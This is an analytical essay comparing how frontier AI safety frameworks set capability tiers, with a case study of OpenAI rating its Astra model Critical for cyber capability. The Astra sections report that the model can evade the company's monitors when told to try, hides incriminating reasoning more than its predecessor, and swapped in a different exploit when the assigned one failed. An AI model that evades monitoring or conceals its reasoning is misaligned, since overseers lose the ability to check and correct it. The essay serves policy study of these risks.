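# How many capability risk tiers a frontier safety framework should use

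## What a capability tier is and what the dispute is about

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the dangerous capabilities it tests for in its most capable models, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and commits to certain steps when a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. Sixteen companies promised to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had published one by December 2025.

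Nine of those twelve policies sort models into tiers by how dangerous they are, with heavier protections for the more dangerous ones. Developers disagree about how many tiers to use. Amazon uses two for each area of danger, while Microsoft uses four. California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework, permits "multiple-tiered thresholds" but doesn't set a number.

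### One model, from test to decision

Amazon's framework is a convenient example because it is short. Amazon's staff run capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, during training and again before launch. To find the outer limit of a new model's ability, they combine automated question sets, attempts by experts to draw harmful output from the model, and uplift studies, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it without.

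The staff then compare the results with a capability threshold, which is a set level of dangerous capability. Amazon has one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crosses it if it can guide a person with no expertise well enough that they could reliably make and use such a weapon, and if it helps materially more than an internet search would.

Below that line, Amazon has no further obligations under the framework. At or above it, the company must add protections before launch. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and tighten security to prevent theft of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A safeguard standard is the set of protections that a developer requires at a given degree of danger. A second round of tests checks whether the protections work, and senior leaders then decide whether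 to launch the model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon recently applied the policy to a reasoning model that it has made generally available.

Amazon's promise covers only release. OpenAI and Meta each have a higher threshold above which a model needs safeguards while the company is still developing it. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight.

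The weak point in this chain is judging whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that some tests can help rule this out but cannot establish it. Staff therefore weigh the test results together with expert opinion and outside evaluations. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because nobody could show that it hadn't.

Since the judgement is uncertain and protections take time to build, developers also want early warning. An alert threshold is a test result that a developer sets below the capability threshold, so that the warning comes before a model reaches the capability threshold. The distance between the two is the safety buffer. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has a version of this. The company tests its most advanced models at least every six months on benchmarks of general abilities, such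 as scientific reasoning and software engineering, and examines a model more closely if the scores are high enough. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses yellow lines for early warning and red lines for intolerable risk, and the two kinds of line mark out zones.

### How to count tiers

In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes four things that a line between tiers could be based on: the computing power used in training, the estimated probability and size of harm, the model's capabilities, and the catastrophic outcomes the model could help bring about. Most developers have settled on capabilities, which track danger better than computing power does and are easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe for which no historical data exist.

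A tier is the band between two neighbouring thresholds. A developer with N thresholds has N + 1 tiers, counting the band below the lowest threshold. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, and therefore three tiers. OpenAI also numbers its tiers 1 to 3, and its description of Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons repeats the definition of High that METR quotes from OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. "Two levels" and "three tiers" therefore describe the same OpenAI policy. The word "level" is best kept for a developer's own names, such as "High".

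A count also has to be specific to a risk domain, an area of danger with its own thresholds, such as cyberattack or automated AI research. People use the word "tier" for at least three things: the bands that thresholds create in a risk domain, the safeguard standards that a developer applies, and the labels that it reports to the public. These can differ in number, so Microsoft can be said to have four, two or three tiers, depending on what one counts. It rates models low, medium, high or critical in each of three domains, which takes three thresholds per domain. It has two deployment rules: low and medium models go out under its ordinary responsible-AI programme, while high and critical models need further review and mitigations. It has three levels of security, with a baseline for all advanced models, stronger measures at high and the strongest at critical.

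NVIDIA's scheme diverges further. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) sets out five grades, MR1 to MR5, on a single scale that covers everything from shop cameras to autonomous agents. A model takes the highest grade it gets for its intended use, capabilities or autonomy. MR1 and MR2 impose the same duty on engineers, which is to document the test results. MR5 requires a detailed assessment and the approval of an independent committee. Any frontier model starts in MR5, so the scheme in effect has one grade for frontier models, although NVIDIA can lower a model to MR4 by technically restricting its use to conditions in which it has tested the model.

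Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* comes closest to one rule per tier. A model rated moderate or lower can be released without specific protections against catastrophic misuse. A high model needs protections before deployment, and a critical one also needs them before further development. The same rules apply to cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer direct or shut down a system. Meta has weakened its commitment for the top tier without changing the number of tiers, so the number alone doesn't show how strict a framework is. In the previous version, which METR quotes, Meta said it would "stop development" of a critical model whose risk it could not mitigate. The current version lets development continue if the risk assessments are complete and validated safeguards reduce the risk.

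xAI has not published a list of capability tiers. xAI (2025) said that its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and should be dishonest less than half the time on a test that pressures them to lie. These are limits on behavior, not capability thresholds, since a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer. xAI (2026) dropped both limits. It now states that the company reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but it doesn't list those tiers. The same sentence appears word for word in OpenAI's document, which does list its own tiers.

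Google DeepMind (2025) built its framework on Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. Anthropic numbers its thresholds and revises them often. METR's *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's policy at version 3.4, the fifth version since February 2026.

| Developer | Risk domain | Thresholds | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Cybersecurity | 2 | 3 |
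| | Chemical and biological | 2 | 3 |
| | Loss of control | 2 | 3 |
| Microsoft | CBRN | 3 | 4 |
| | Offensive cyberoperations | 3 | 4 |
| | Advanced autonomy, including AI research | 3 | 4 |
| | Loss of control; harmful manipulation | None yet | None yet |
| Amazon | CBRN | 1 | 2 |
| | Offensive cyber operations | 1 | 2 |
| | Automated AI research | 1 | 2 |
| xAI | CBRN; cyber; loss of control; harmful manipulation | None published | None published |
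| NVIDIA (Simkin and colleagues) | One scale for all products | 4 | 5, with frontier models starting in the top one |
| OpenAI | Cyber; CBRN; loss of control (none for harmful manipulation) | 2 each | 3 each |
| Google DeepMind | Several | At least 1 each, plus a tracked level in certain domains | At least 2 each, plus 1 where there is a tracked level |
| Anthropic (METR) | CBRN, as of version 2.2 (May 2025) | 2 | 3 |

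The same label can mean different things at different companies. For biological weapons, most developers use roughly the same central threshold, which Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes as significant help to people with limited scientific expertise. Amazon puts its only threshold there and calls it Critical, while OpenAI puts its lower threshold there and calls it High. Microsoft rates a model high if it helps someone with a general science education, and critical if it gives a low-skilled person a much easier path. Most of the disagreement about the number of tiers is therefore about which further thresholds, below or above this one, are worth having.

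### Fewer lines or more

Developers set thresholds in advance so that they do not have to improvise when a model is ready and a launch date is near. The argument for fewer tiers is that a tier is unnecessary if it doesn't change what the developer does. Microsoft's low and medium tiers, for example, have the same release rule, so staff could spend weeks arguing over which one a model belongs in without changing how it is released.

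Extra thresholds also produce extra borderline cases. Suppose capability is measured on a 100-point scale and tests are accurate to within 5 points in either direction. One threshold leaves a 10-point range in which the tests can't establish which side a model is on, and four well-spaced thresholds leave 40 points. If a developer resolves doubt by assuming the model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI has done, it will announce more crossings that turn out to mean little. After many alarms that needed no action, its staff and the public may respond to new ones more slowly or weakly, which is called alarm fatigue.

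Vague wording makes this worse. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published policies against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18%, and no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. They concluded that the commitments are often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do. They scored only the documents, so some companies may be stricter in practice. Still, a developer that cannot precisely define two tier boundaries is unlikely to define four any better.

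The case for more tiers starts from how much a model's danger can rise between two thresholds. Amazon has one threshold for automated AI research, a model that can replace human researchers and fully automate the work. Microsoft has three thresholds for roughly the same capability, which separate four tiers. Its low tier covers software tasks that take a person less than an hour, medium covers tasks that take a few hours, high covers tasks that take several days, and critical is full automation of AI research at a fraction of the human cost. A model family could go from one-hour tasks to tasks of several days and cross two of Microsoft's thresholds without crossing Amazon's. This is called escalation within a tier, because the danger rises while the model's tier stays the same.

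Wide tiers can also leave a developer too little time to prepare protections. Frontier Model Forum notes that protections against CBRN and advanced cyber risks may take significant resources and lead time, and Microsoft concedes that security for critical models needs further work and investment. If the only threshold is the one at which protections are required, a company may not learn that it needs them until it already has the model. It must then delay the launch or persuade itself that the threshold is a little higher, and commercial pressure favors the second choice.

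Advocates of few tiers reasonably reply that risk can be measured in fine detail without adding more tiers. Simkin and colleagues score individual hazards from 1 to 64 and use the scores to compare risks, but keep only a few approval rules. Meta promises to publish evaluation results with each release, and to issue expedited updates if it sees an unprecedentedly rapid rise in relevant capabilities. That duty depends on the speed of change, so it needs no extra tier. But a published score doesn't require anyone to act unless a threshold is attached to it. Meta also decides for itself what counts as unprecedented, and a steady rise might never qualify.

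The two sides disagree less than they appear to. If a lower tier requires the developer to act, by testing more often, notifying a regulator or starting to build stronger security, someone who wants few tiers has no principled reason to reject it. The remaining dispute is partly about whether tests can tell the tiers apart and whether models move through a tier faster than a company can build the next set of protections, which are questions of fact. The harder disagreement is over a tier like Microsoft's medium, which changes only the label. Its value depends on whether people who see the label prepare for the next tier or learn to ignore the label.

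## OpenAI: from four levels to two, and the first model rated Critical

Until April 2025, OpenAI had a medium tier that, like Microsoft's, changed a model's label but not what the company had to do. OpenAI then dropped the tier, and less than sixteen months later one of its models came so close to the highest remaining threshold that the company could not tell whether the model had crossed it. This is only one case, but it shows how a framework worked in practice after a developer merged tiers.

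### The 2023 scale

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) in each of four risk domains: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. Model autonomy covered a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and do AI research.

Staff graded each model twice. The pre-mitigation grade described the worst the model could do without protections, including after fine-tuning for a particular misuse. For the post-mitigation grade, staff repeated the tests with protections in place. OpenAI would release a model only if its post-mitigation grade was Medium or below, and would develop it further only if that grade was High or below. Security requirements depended on the pre-mitigation grade, because a thief who steals the weights can get around the protections. OpenAI had to harden its systems against theft by the time a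 model's pre-mitigation grade reached High.

Under OpenAI's 2023 definitions, a model that could guide someone who had taken one introductory biology course through making a known biological weapon would have been rated High. OpenAI could not release such a model until refusals, restricted access or other protections lowered its rating to Medium, at which a model gives useful help to experts but doesn't enable beginners to make such a weapon.

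OpenAI wanted a graded scale so that it could "get in front of escalating threats" and fit its protections more closely to each one. To leave enough time for the slower protections, OpenAI (2023) planned to forecast when models would reach the higher levels. Its staff would report every month to a Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal leaders who recommend what safeguards to require. They would also test again whenever effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, more than doubled.

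OpenAI called its thresholds speculative. Crossing into Critical could stop development, and crossing into High could stop a release. Crossing from Low into Medium required no action, although people would have looked there first for early warning.

### Dropping Low and Medium

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the policy, has only two named levels. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. By severe harm, OpenAI means that thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. A model is Critical if it opens an unprecedented route to such harm. High models need safeguards before release and appropriate security during development. Critical models also need safeguards against severe harm during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

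Counting the range below the lower threshold as a tier, OpenAI went from four tiers to three. It wrote in the change log that it was removing "low" and "medium" because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a post published the same day, OpenAI presented the two remaining thresholds as clearer and tied to specific commitments.

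The explanation is about half right. The threshold between Low and Medium had never triggered anything. But Medium did have a practical use, because the 2023 rule allowed the release only of models rated Medium or lower once their protections were counted. Staff who wanted to release a High model had to show that its protections brought it back within the written description of Medium. The 2025 version replaces that fixed target with a judgement by the Safety Advisory Group on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The group may take into account the danger that other companies' models already pose.

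OpenAI gave a decent reason for this change elsewhere in the same change log, which is that a company can usually reduce risk without reducing capability. For example, it can monitor for suspicious accounts and ban them, which doesn't change the model's score on a capability test. Under a rule that required a lower score, these measures would not have counted. The new rule is defensible, but it changed how OpenAI decides on releases, so "not operationally involved" is misleading.

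### What outsiders could learn from a Medium rating

OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 under its 2023 policy and published preparedness findings for each. The policy barred the release of any model with a post-mitigation grade above Medium. The threshold between Low and Medium was therefore the only one across which the public could see released models' final grades differ, although OpenAI's staff had no use for it.

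How much a reader could learn from a model's grade varied by domain. In persuasion, a Low model could write something as convincing as a low-quality article. A Medium model could match a typical op-ed or a conversation with a random person, which OpenAI thought would make it a significant aid to scammers and political campaigns. A High model had to be as persuasive as someone who changes a whole country. The gap between Medium and High was so wide that a model could improve for years and remain Medium, and readers would learn little from Medium grades after the first.

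The grades in cybersecurity and CBRN weapons were more informative. A Medium cyber model made skilled attackers substantially more productive, for instance by more than halving the time for key tasks, while a Low one helped only with side work such as translation. Since April 2025, OpenAI has classed both kinds of model as "below High".

Persuasion lost its public grade because OpenAI removed it from the framework, so keeping the Medium label would not have preserved the grade. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

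Capture-the-flag exercises, in which a solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, provide some evidence of how far a model's abilities could rise inside the enlarged bottom tier. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, from December 2025, reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The score nearly tripled in three months, but OpenAI did not treat a model as High in cybersecurity until February 2026.

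OpenAI noticed the rise anyway, published the scores, and began planning as though each new model could be High. It had done something similar in June 2025, when it described the protections it was preparing as its models approached High in biology. Both episodes support the view that a developer can prepare for a threshold without a lower one. Both efforts depended on OpenAI choosing to act early, though the 2025 framework did commit it to start work on safeguards once a model appeared likely to cross a threshold.

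### Two criticisms of the new design

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, set out several fundamental disagreements with OpenAI's framework in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He objects that the framework covers only dangers that OpenAI can name in advance and measure. To qualify for a threshold, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. He also objects that OpenAI expects ordinary layers of protection to handle High models and probably Critical ones too.

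Both objections affect how useful the levels are, though neither is about the number of levels. Adding tiers won't help detect a danger that has no agreed test. And if Critical calls for more of the same response as High, the top threshold is less of a barrier than its name suggests.

The best reply to his complaint about measurement is that staff can't enforce a threshold they can't test for. OpenAI also keeps a separate list of research categories, such as sabotage of safeguards and deliberate underperformance on tests, for dangers it does not yet know how to measure. The 2025 text seemed to address his objection about ordinary protections, since it required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company had worked out what protections would be good enough, but this would help only if OpenAI actually halted.

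*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary posted online, focuses more on where the thresholds sit. Its author found the High threshold for cyber vague and the Critical one extremely high, and worried that a model might give human attackers a huge boost before it automated anything. The author thought the stakes were fairly low for models that customers use over the internet, because small-scale misuse would probably come to light before large-scale misuse, and the developer could then withdraw the model. That argument is reasonable for misuse by customers, but it doesn't cover stolen weights or a model that causes harm while the developer is still training and testing it.

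### The distance from High to Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It rates a model Critical if the model can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity, without human help, against "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a way to attack software through a flaw that its maker doesn't yet know about. A model also qualifies as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

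Models with very different capabilities can fall between these definitions. One might be able to break into an ordinary company's network, while another might find a new flaw in a single well-defended browser but fail against most other hardened systems. Both are rated High, so OpenAI must apply the same protections to both.

In its 2025 revision, OpenAI also redefined the levels it kept, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of removing the others.

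| Level | Cyber definition in 2023 | Cyber definition in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps only with side tasks, such as translation | No named level |
| Medium | Makes attackers much more productive, for example twice as fast at key tasks | No named level |
| High | Develops valuable exploits against hardened targets unaided, or carries out attacks from a detailed plan | Removes bottlenecks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and use of relevant flaws |
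| Critical | Develops zero-day exploits across all software unaided, or devises and executes new attacks on hardened targets | Does so in many hardened critical systems, or devises and executes new attacks on hardened targets |

On a plain reading, OpenAI lowered both thresholds. A model no longer has to defeat hardened targets to be rated High, or all software to be rated Critical.

OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model released that month, had the relevant protections, and that GPT-5.4, released in March, was the first general-purpose model to have them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the last major model before Astra, was also High. OpenAI has said that it strengthened its cyber protections with each launch after February, so GPT-5.5 was probably High too.

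Readers could not easily compare these models. OpenAI had judged High capability with its own capture-the-flag exercises and the CVE-Bench benchmark, but later retired both because models were scoring near the maximum. Tests that show a model has entered a tier often can't show how far the next model has moved into it. OpenAI also changed how it scored one of the newer benchmarks between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with Astra, gives the clearest figures on movement above the High threshold.

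| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench: reverse-engineering programs without source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench: breaking software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber: attacking real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench: long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

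Irregular, a security company that tests AI systems, ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench. The gap between the models is large on all four tests, and would have been large even without the threshold OpenAI put between them.

OpenAI handles the same problem better in biology, where it published four tests for Critical capability and a provisional passing score for each. In one test, a model predicts how well variants of a virus shell will assemble. The passing score is 0.600, and Astra scored 0.528 against GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529. Another test covers the effects of changes to a protein. Its passing score is 0.60, and Astra's best score was 0.40, up from 0.30. Readers can see that Astra is short of Critical in biology and roughly how fast models are approaching it, without another tier. The card has no comparable set of passing scores for Critical in cybersecurity.

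OpenAI admits that it struggled to set most of these cutoffs, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Whether a model reaches a cutoff can also depend on how its refusals are counted. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge used for the High threshold, where the cutoff was 80%, Astra scored 63% if refusals counted as failures and 90% if they counted as successes. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is the cautious choice because a determined attacker may get around refusals.

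### Astra in August and September 2026

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. Staff had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. OpenAI promised stricter isolation, stronger protection of the weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent, including during training, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

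A security incident during internal testing that summer, which did not involve Astra, had already led OpenAI to tighten its controls. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful work. The largest planned run was still on hold, although smaller ones continued.

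OpenAI also said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework because it needed an approach beyond the current one. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as rewriting the whole rulebook, a stronger claim than any in OpenAI's post.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as the company's first Critical model and stated that the safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later.

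The best evidence for the rating comes from long experiments on real software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and common research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra first broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts found that this version lacked some of the browser's normal defenses, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra took up to 12 hours to find new flaws in a hardened operating system and use one to gain full control from an ordinary account.

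Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence than it looks. The benchmark tests whether models can exploit known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, and Astra had probably seen some of those flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and it also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

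Irregular's results make the Critical rating less certain. Astra found zero-day flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems, but the detailed accounts cover only one browser and one operating system. Reasonable evaluators could have rated Astra at the top of High. OpenAI chose the more cautious rating, which is easy to defend given the experiments on real software.

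Under the 2023 wording, the cautious answer would have been less obvious. That version defined High as developing valuable exploits against hardened targets without human help, which describes Astra's browser attack almost exactly. Critical required either exploits across all software or a new attack strategy executed from start to finish. Astra might have met the second condition, but OpenAI's case for the Critical rating rests mainly on Astra's exploits. So the revision that removed two levels probably also made OpenAI more likely to call Astra Critical. In this case, where OpenAI put its top threshold mattered more than how many other thresholds it had.

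### Whether OpenAI halted development

For a Critical model, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. It paused certain training for two weeks, citing the security incident. After August 7, it paused the Astra work that fell short of the new controls and continued the work that met them. It restarted the large training run on August 28, before announcing that Astra was Critical.

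OpenAI could argue that it complied. It did not conclude that Astra was Critical until around the start of September, and by then it had described a demanding set of controls. The rule also allows development to resume once the company has specified a standard. But OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, without firm proof that it has reached that threshold. If OpenAI had done the same for the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, the rule would have taken effect on August 7. OpenAI also never added a Critical standard to the framework, although an appendix there describes the safeguards for High models.

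OpenAI had expected to do that work earlier, writing in April 2025 that it would probably update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. When Astra arrived, the top tier still had only a placeholder for its safeguard standard, so OpenAI had to develop the standard while working on the model. OpenAI did pause, and the pause was costly, but it followed the rule's purpose better than its wording. An outsider reading the 2025 text would have expected something closer to a full stop.

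OpenAI eventually required mostly stronger versions of the safeguards it already had, as Mowshowitz had expected. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated monitors read Astra's reasoning and can stop its work. OpenAI released the model widely but limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that ordinary users could get help with defensive work such as reviewing code, while OpenAI blocked them from creating exploits.

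OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can sometimes escape the company's monitors when testers instruct it to try, and that it is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI also found Astra better behaved than its predecessor in most other tests, so the monitors should have less to catch. But the company's finding that its Critical safeguards were sufficient for one release does not mean the problem is solved.

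### Whether another tier would have forced action sooner

About six months passed between OpenAI's first High cyber model and its warning that Astra might be Critical. An extra threshold between High and Critical would have helped only if a model before Astra had crossed it.

On FrontierCyber, which can serve as a rough scale, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and Astra solved 86. If OpenAI had set a threshold at 60, Astra would have crossed it just as the company had to consider whether the model was Critical, so the threshold would have given no warning. GPT-5.6 Sol would have crossed a threshold at 30, but nobody could have known in advance which number would be useful. Models that improve in large jumps can also skip a narrow tier entirely.

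OpenAI's actions in August suggest that it wanted a threshold at about the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. It now requires its new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model "of Sol capability or higher". After August 7 it added a requirement for Astra that covers every use of the model with tools. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High, so OpenAI has in effect created a threshold inside or at the edge of the High tier that triggers a monitoring requirement, but it has not named the threshold or added it to the framework.

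An earlier version of that threshold would have required OpenAI to act before the security incident if it had made safeguards mandatory in research and been set at a capability level low enough to cover the models involved. Before the summer, OpenAI's monitoring concentrated on coding agents and the largest training runs, and did not cover all research work in which models used tools. The company later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, but its framework required most of them only for release or large-scale internal use.

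OpenAI could have achieved this without another tier by adding the duty to High. But it estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so applying it to every High model since February would have been expensive, and perhaps unnecessary for the weaker ones. An intermediate tier lets a developer delay an expensive protection until models are dangerous enough to justify it, which is a better argument for adding one than the general appeal of finer measurement.

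Writing the Critical standard takes little effort compared with running the protections, so OpenAI could have made it a condition of releasing the first High model. It already takes this approach to AI self-improvement, describing High as the point by which it must have made significant progress on the investments needed for Critical. If it had done the same in cybersecurity, it would have needed a Critical standard by February 2026. That would have addressed the most obvious failure in the Astra episode without adding to its two existing thresholds.

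### What comes after version 2

As of early December 2026, OpenAI had not published a third version of the Preparedness Framework, so nobody outside the company knows how many levels it will have. OpenAI issued a separate document for regulators in May 2026, but that document did not replace the framework, which it described as the foundation of OpenAI's approach.

OpenAI's newer publications organize protections differently. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, the company argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework to codify the practice. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, groups protections by stage: research, internal use and public release. A model can move through all three stages without its capability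 changing, so stages don't replace tiers, but they address the gap in research safeguards exposed over the summer.

OpenAI has also proposed successive thresholds that all leading developers would share. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the thresholds would depend on how far a system exceeds human abilities, and developers would have to show at each one that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not specified where that threshold would be or what would count as passing. Google DeepMind has moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI's 2025 revision by adding a level below its critical one.

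## Google DeepMind: a new tier added below the critical one

In April 2026, a year after OpenAI dropped its lower levels, Google added two thresholds below the ones at which it expects severe harm. They appear in version 3.1 of the framework for models from Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. One was an older threshold under a new name, and Google deleted a different threshold at the same time, so the total remained the same as it had been since 2024.

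### Seven thresholds in every version

Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then define the minimum capabilities the model would need. The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had seven of these levels. Google has since merged, moved and renamed thresholds in three revisions, but the total has stayed at seven.

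| Risk domain | Version 1.0, May 2024 | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, later CBRN | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1, plus 1 tracked |
| Cyberattack | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AI research | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Autonomy | 1 | None | None | None |
| Misalignment | None | 2 (exploratory) | 2 (exploratory) | 1 tracked, in a domain shared with AI research |
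| Harmful manipulation | None | None | 1 (exploratory) | 1 (exploratory) |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Nearly every critical level has the number 1 in its name, but the number rarely marks a step on a scale. In 2024, cyberattack had one level 1 threshold for a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organizations, and another for a model that could enable an amateur to carry out a sophisticated attack, for example on critical infrastructure. These were separate routes to harm, and a model could have crossed either threshold first, so they did not give Google three ordered tiers the way High and Critical give OpenAI three.

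Only AI research and misalignment have ever had a level 2. In AI research, level 1 originally meant significantly speeding up the work of a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, and level 2 meant fully automating that work. Since February 2025 Google has called both thresholds level 1 and distinguished them by name. It still ranks full automation higher, recommending stronger security for it.

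In 2024, Google planned to add higher critical levels as models approached the existing ones. The second version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) again listed higher levels as future work. By April 2026, Google had not added a higher level to any of its original domains.

Before adding the new tier, Google DeepMind had mostly merged thresholds. In version 2.0, it replaced two biological thresholds, one for helping amateurs make known agents and one for helping experts develop new ones, with a single CBRN threshold for helping people with few resources. It dropped the autonomy domain, which concerned models that rent hardware and run copies of themselves, because the new misalignment section covered most of that risk. It also scrapped a four-step scale of deployment protections, whose highest step had called for protections that nobody yet knew how to build, and applied the process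 from the second-highest step to every critical level. This last change made the rules stricter for any model that Google would have put on one of the lower steps, so fewer tiers don't always mean weaker rules.

Google merged its two cyber thresholds in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), removing the one for cheap automated attacks on poorly defended organizations and keeping the one for high-impact attacks. Both had the same recommended security and deployment process, so the merger didn't change Google's obligations. But Google also made the remaining threshold vaguer. To meet it in version 2.0, a model had to cut the resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. In version 3.0, it has to provide "sufficient uplift" to add expected harm at severe scale. Google also removed its example of accelerated AI research, a doubling of the 2020–2024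 rate of progress. Google DeepMind attributed the revision partly to lessons from using earlier versions. The numbers may have been hard to measure, but without them readers have little to check a rating against.

### What a tracked level requires

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) introduced Tracked Capability Levels for risks that Google considers significant but not severe. There are two, one for CBRN weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness.

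The CBRN tracked level closely resembles the critical one. Both apply to a model that gives "uplift", or added ability, to people or groups with low to medium resources in a set of reference scenarios. The model reaches the critical level if this uplift results in additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI, and the tracked level if it results in a material risk of CBRN attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm".

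Under version 3.0, Google could release a model that was below every critical level without taking further steps under the framework. A model at a tracked level now needs safeguards and a residual risk assessment, an estimate of the danger that remains once the safeguards are in place. An internal governance body must accept that assessment before Google releases the model.

| Requirement | Below both levels | Tracked level | Critical level |
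|---|---|---|---|
| Residual risk assessment before release | No | Yes | Yes |
| Safety case | No | No | Yes |
| Security of the weights | No specific requirement | Google must judge it adequate | Recommended level: 2+ for misuse, 3 or 4 for AI research |
| Alert threshold to give early warning | No | No | Yes |

A safety case is an argument, set out so that others can assess it, that the developer has reduced a severe risk to an acceptable level. The security levels follow a scale from RAND, a research organization. Google added level 2+, which is RAND's second level plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google can use less security than recommended if it judges the protection adequate, for example because other developers protect similar models to the same degree. The safety case is therefore the only firm difference between what the tracked and critical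 tiers require before release.

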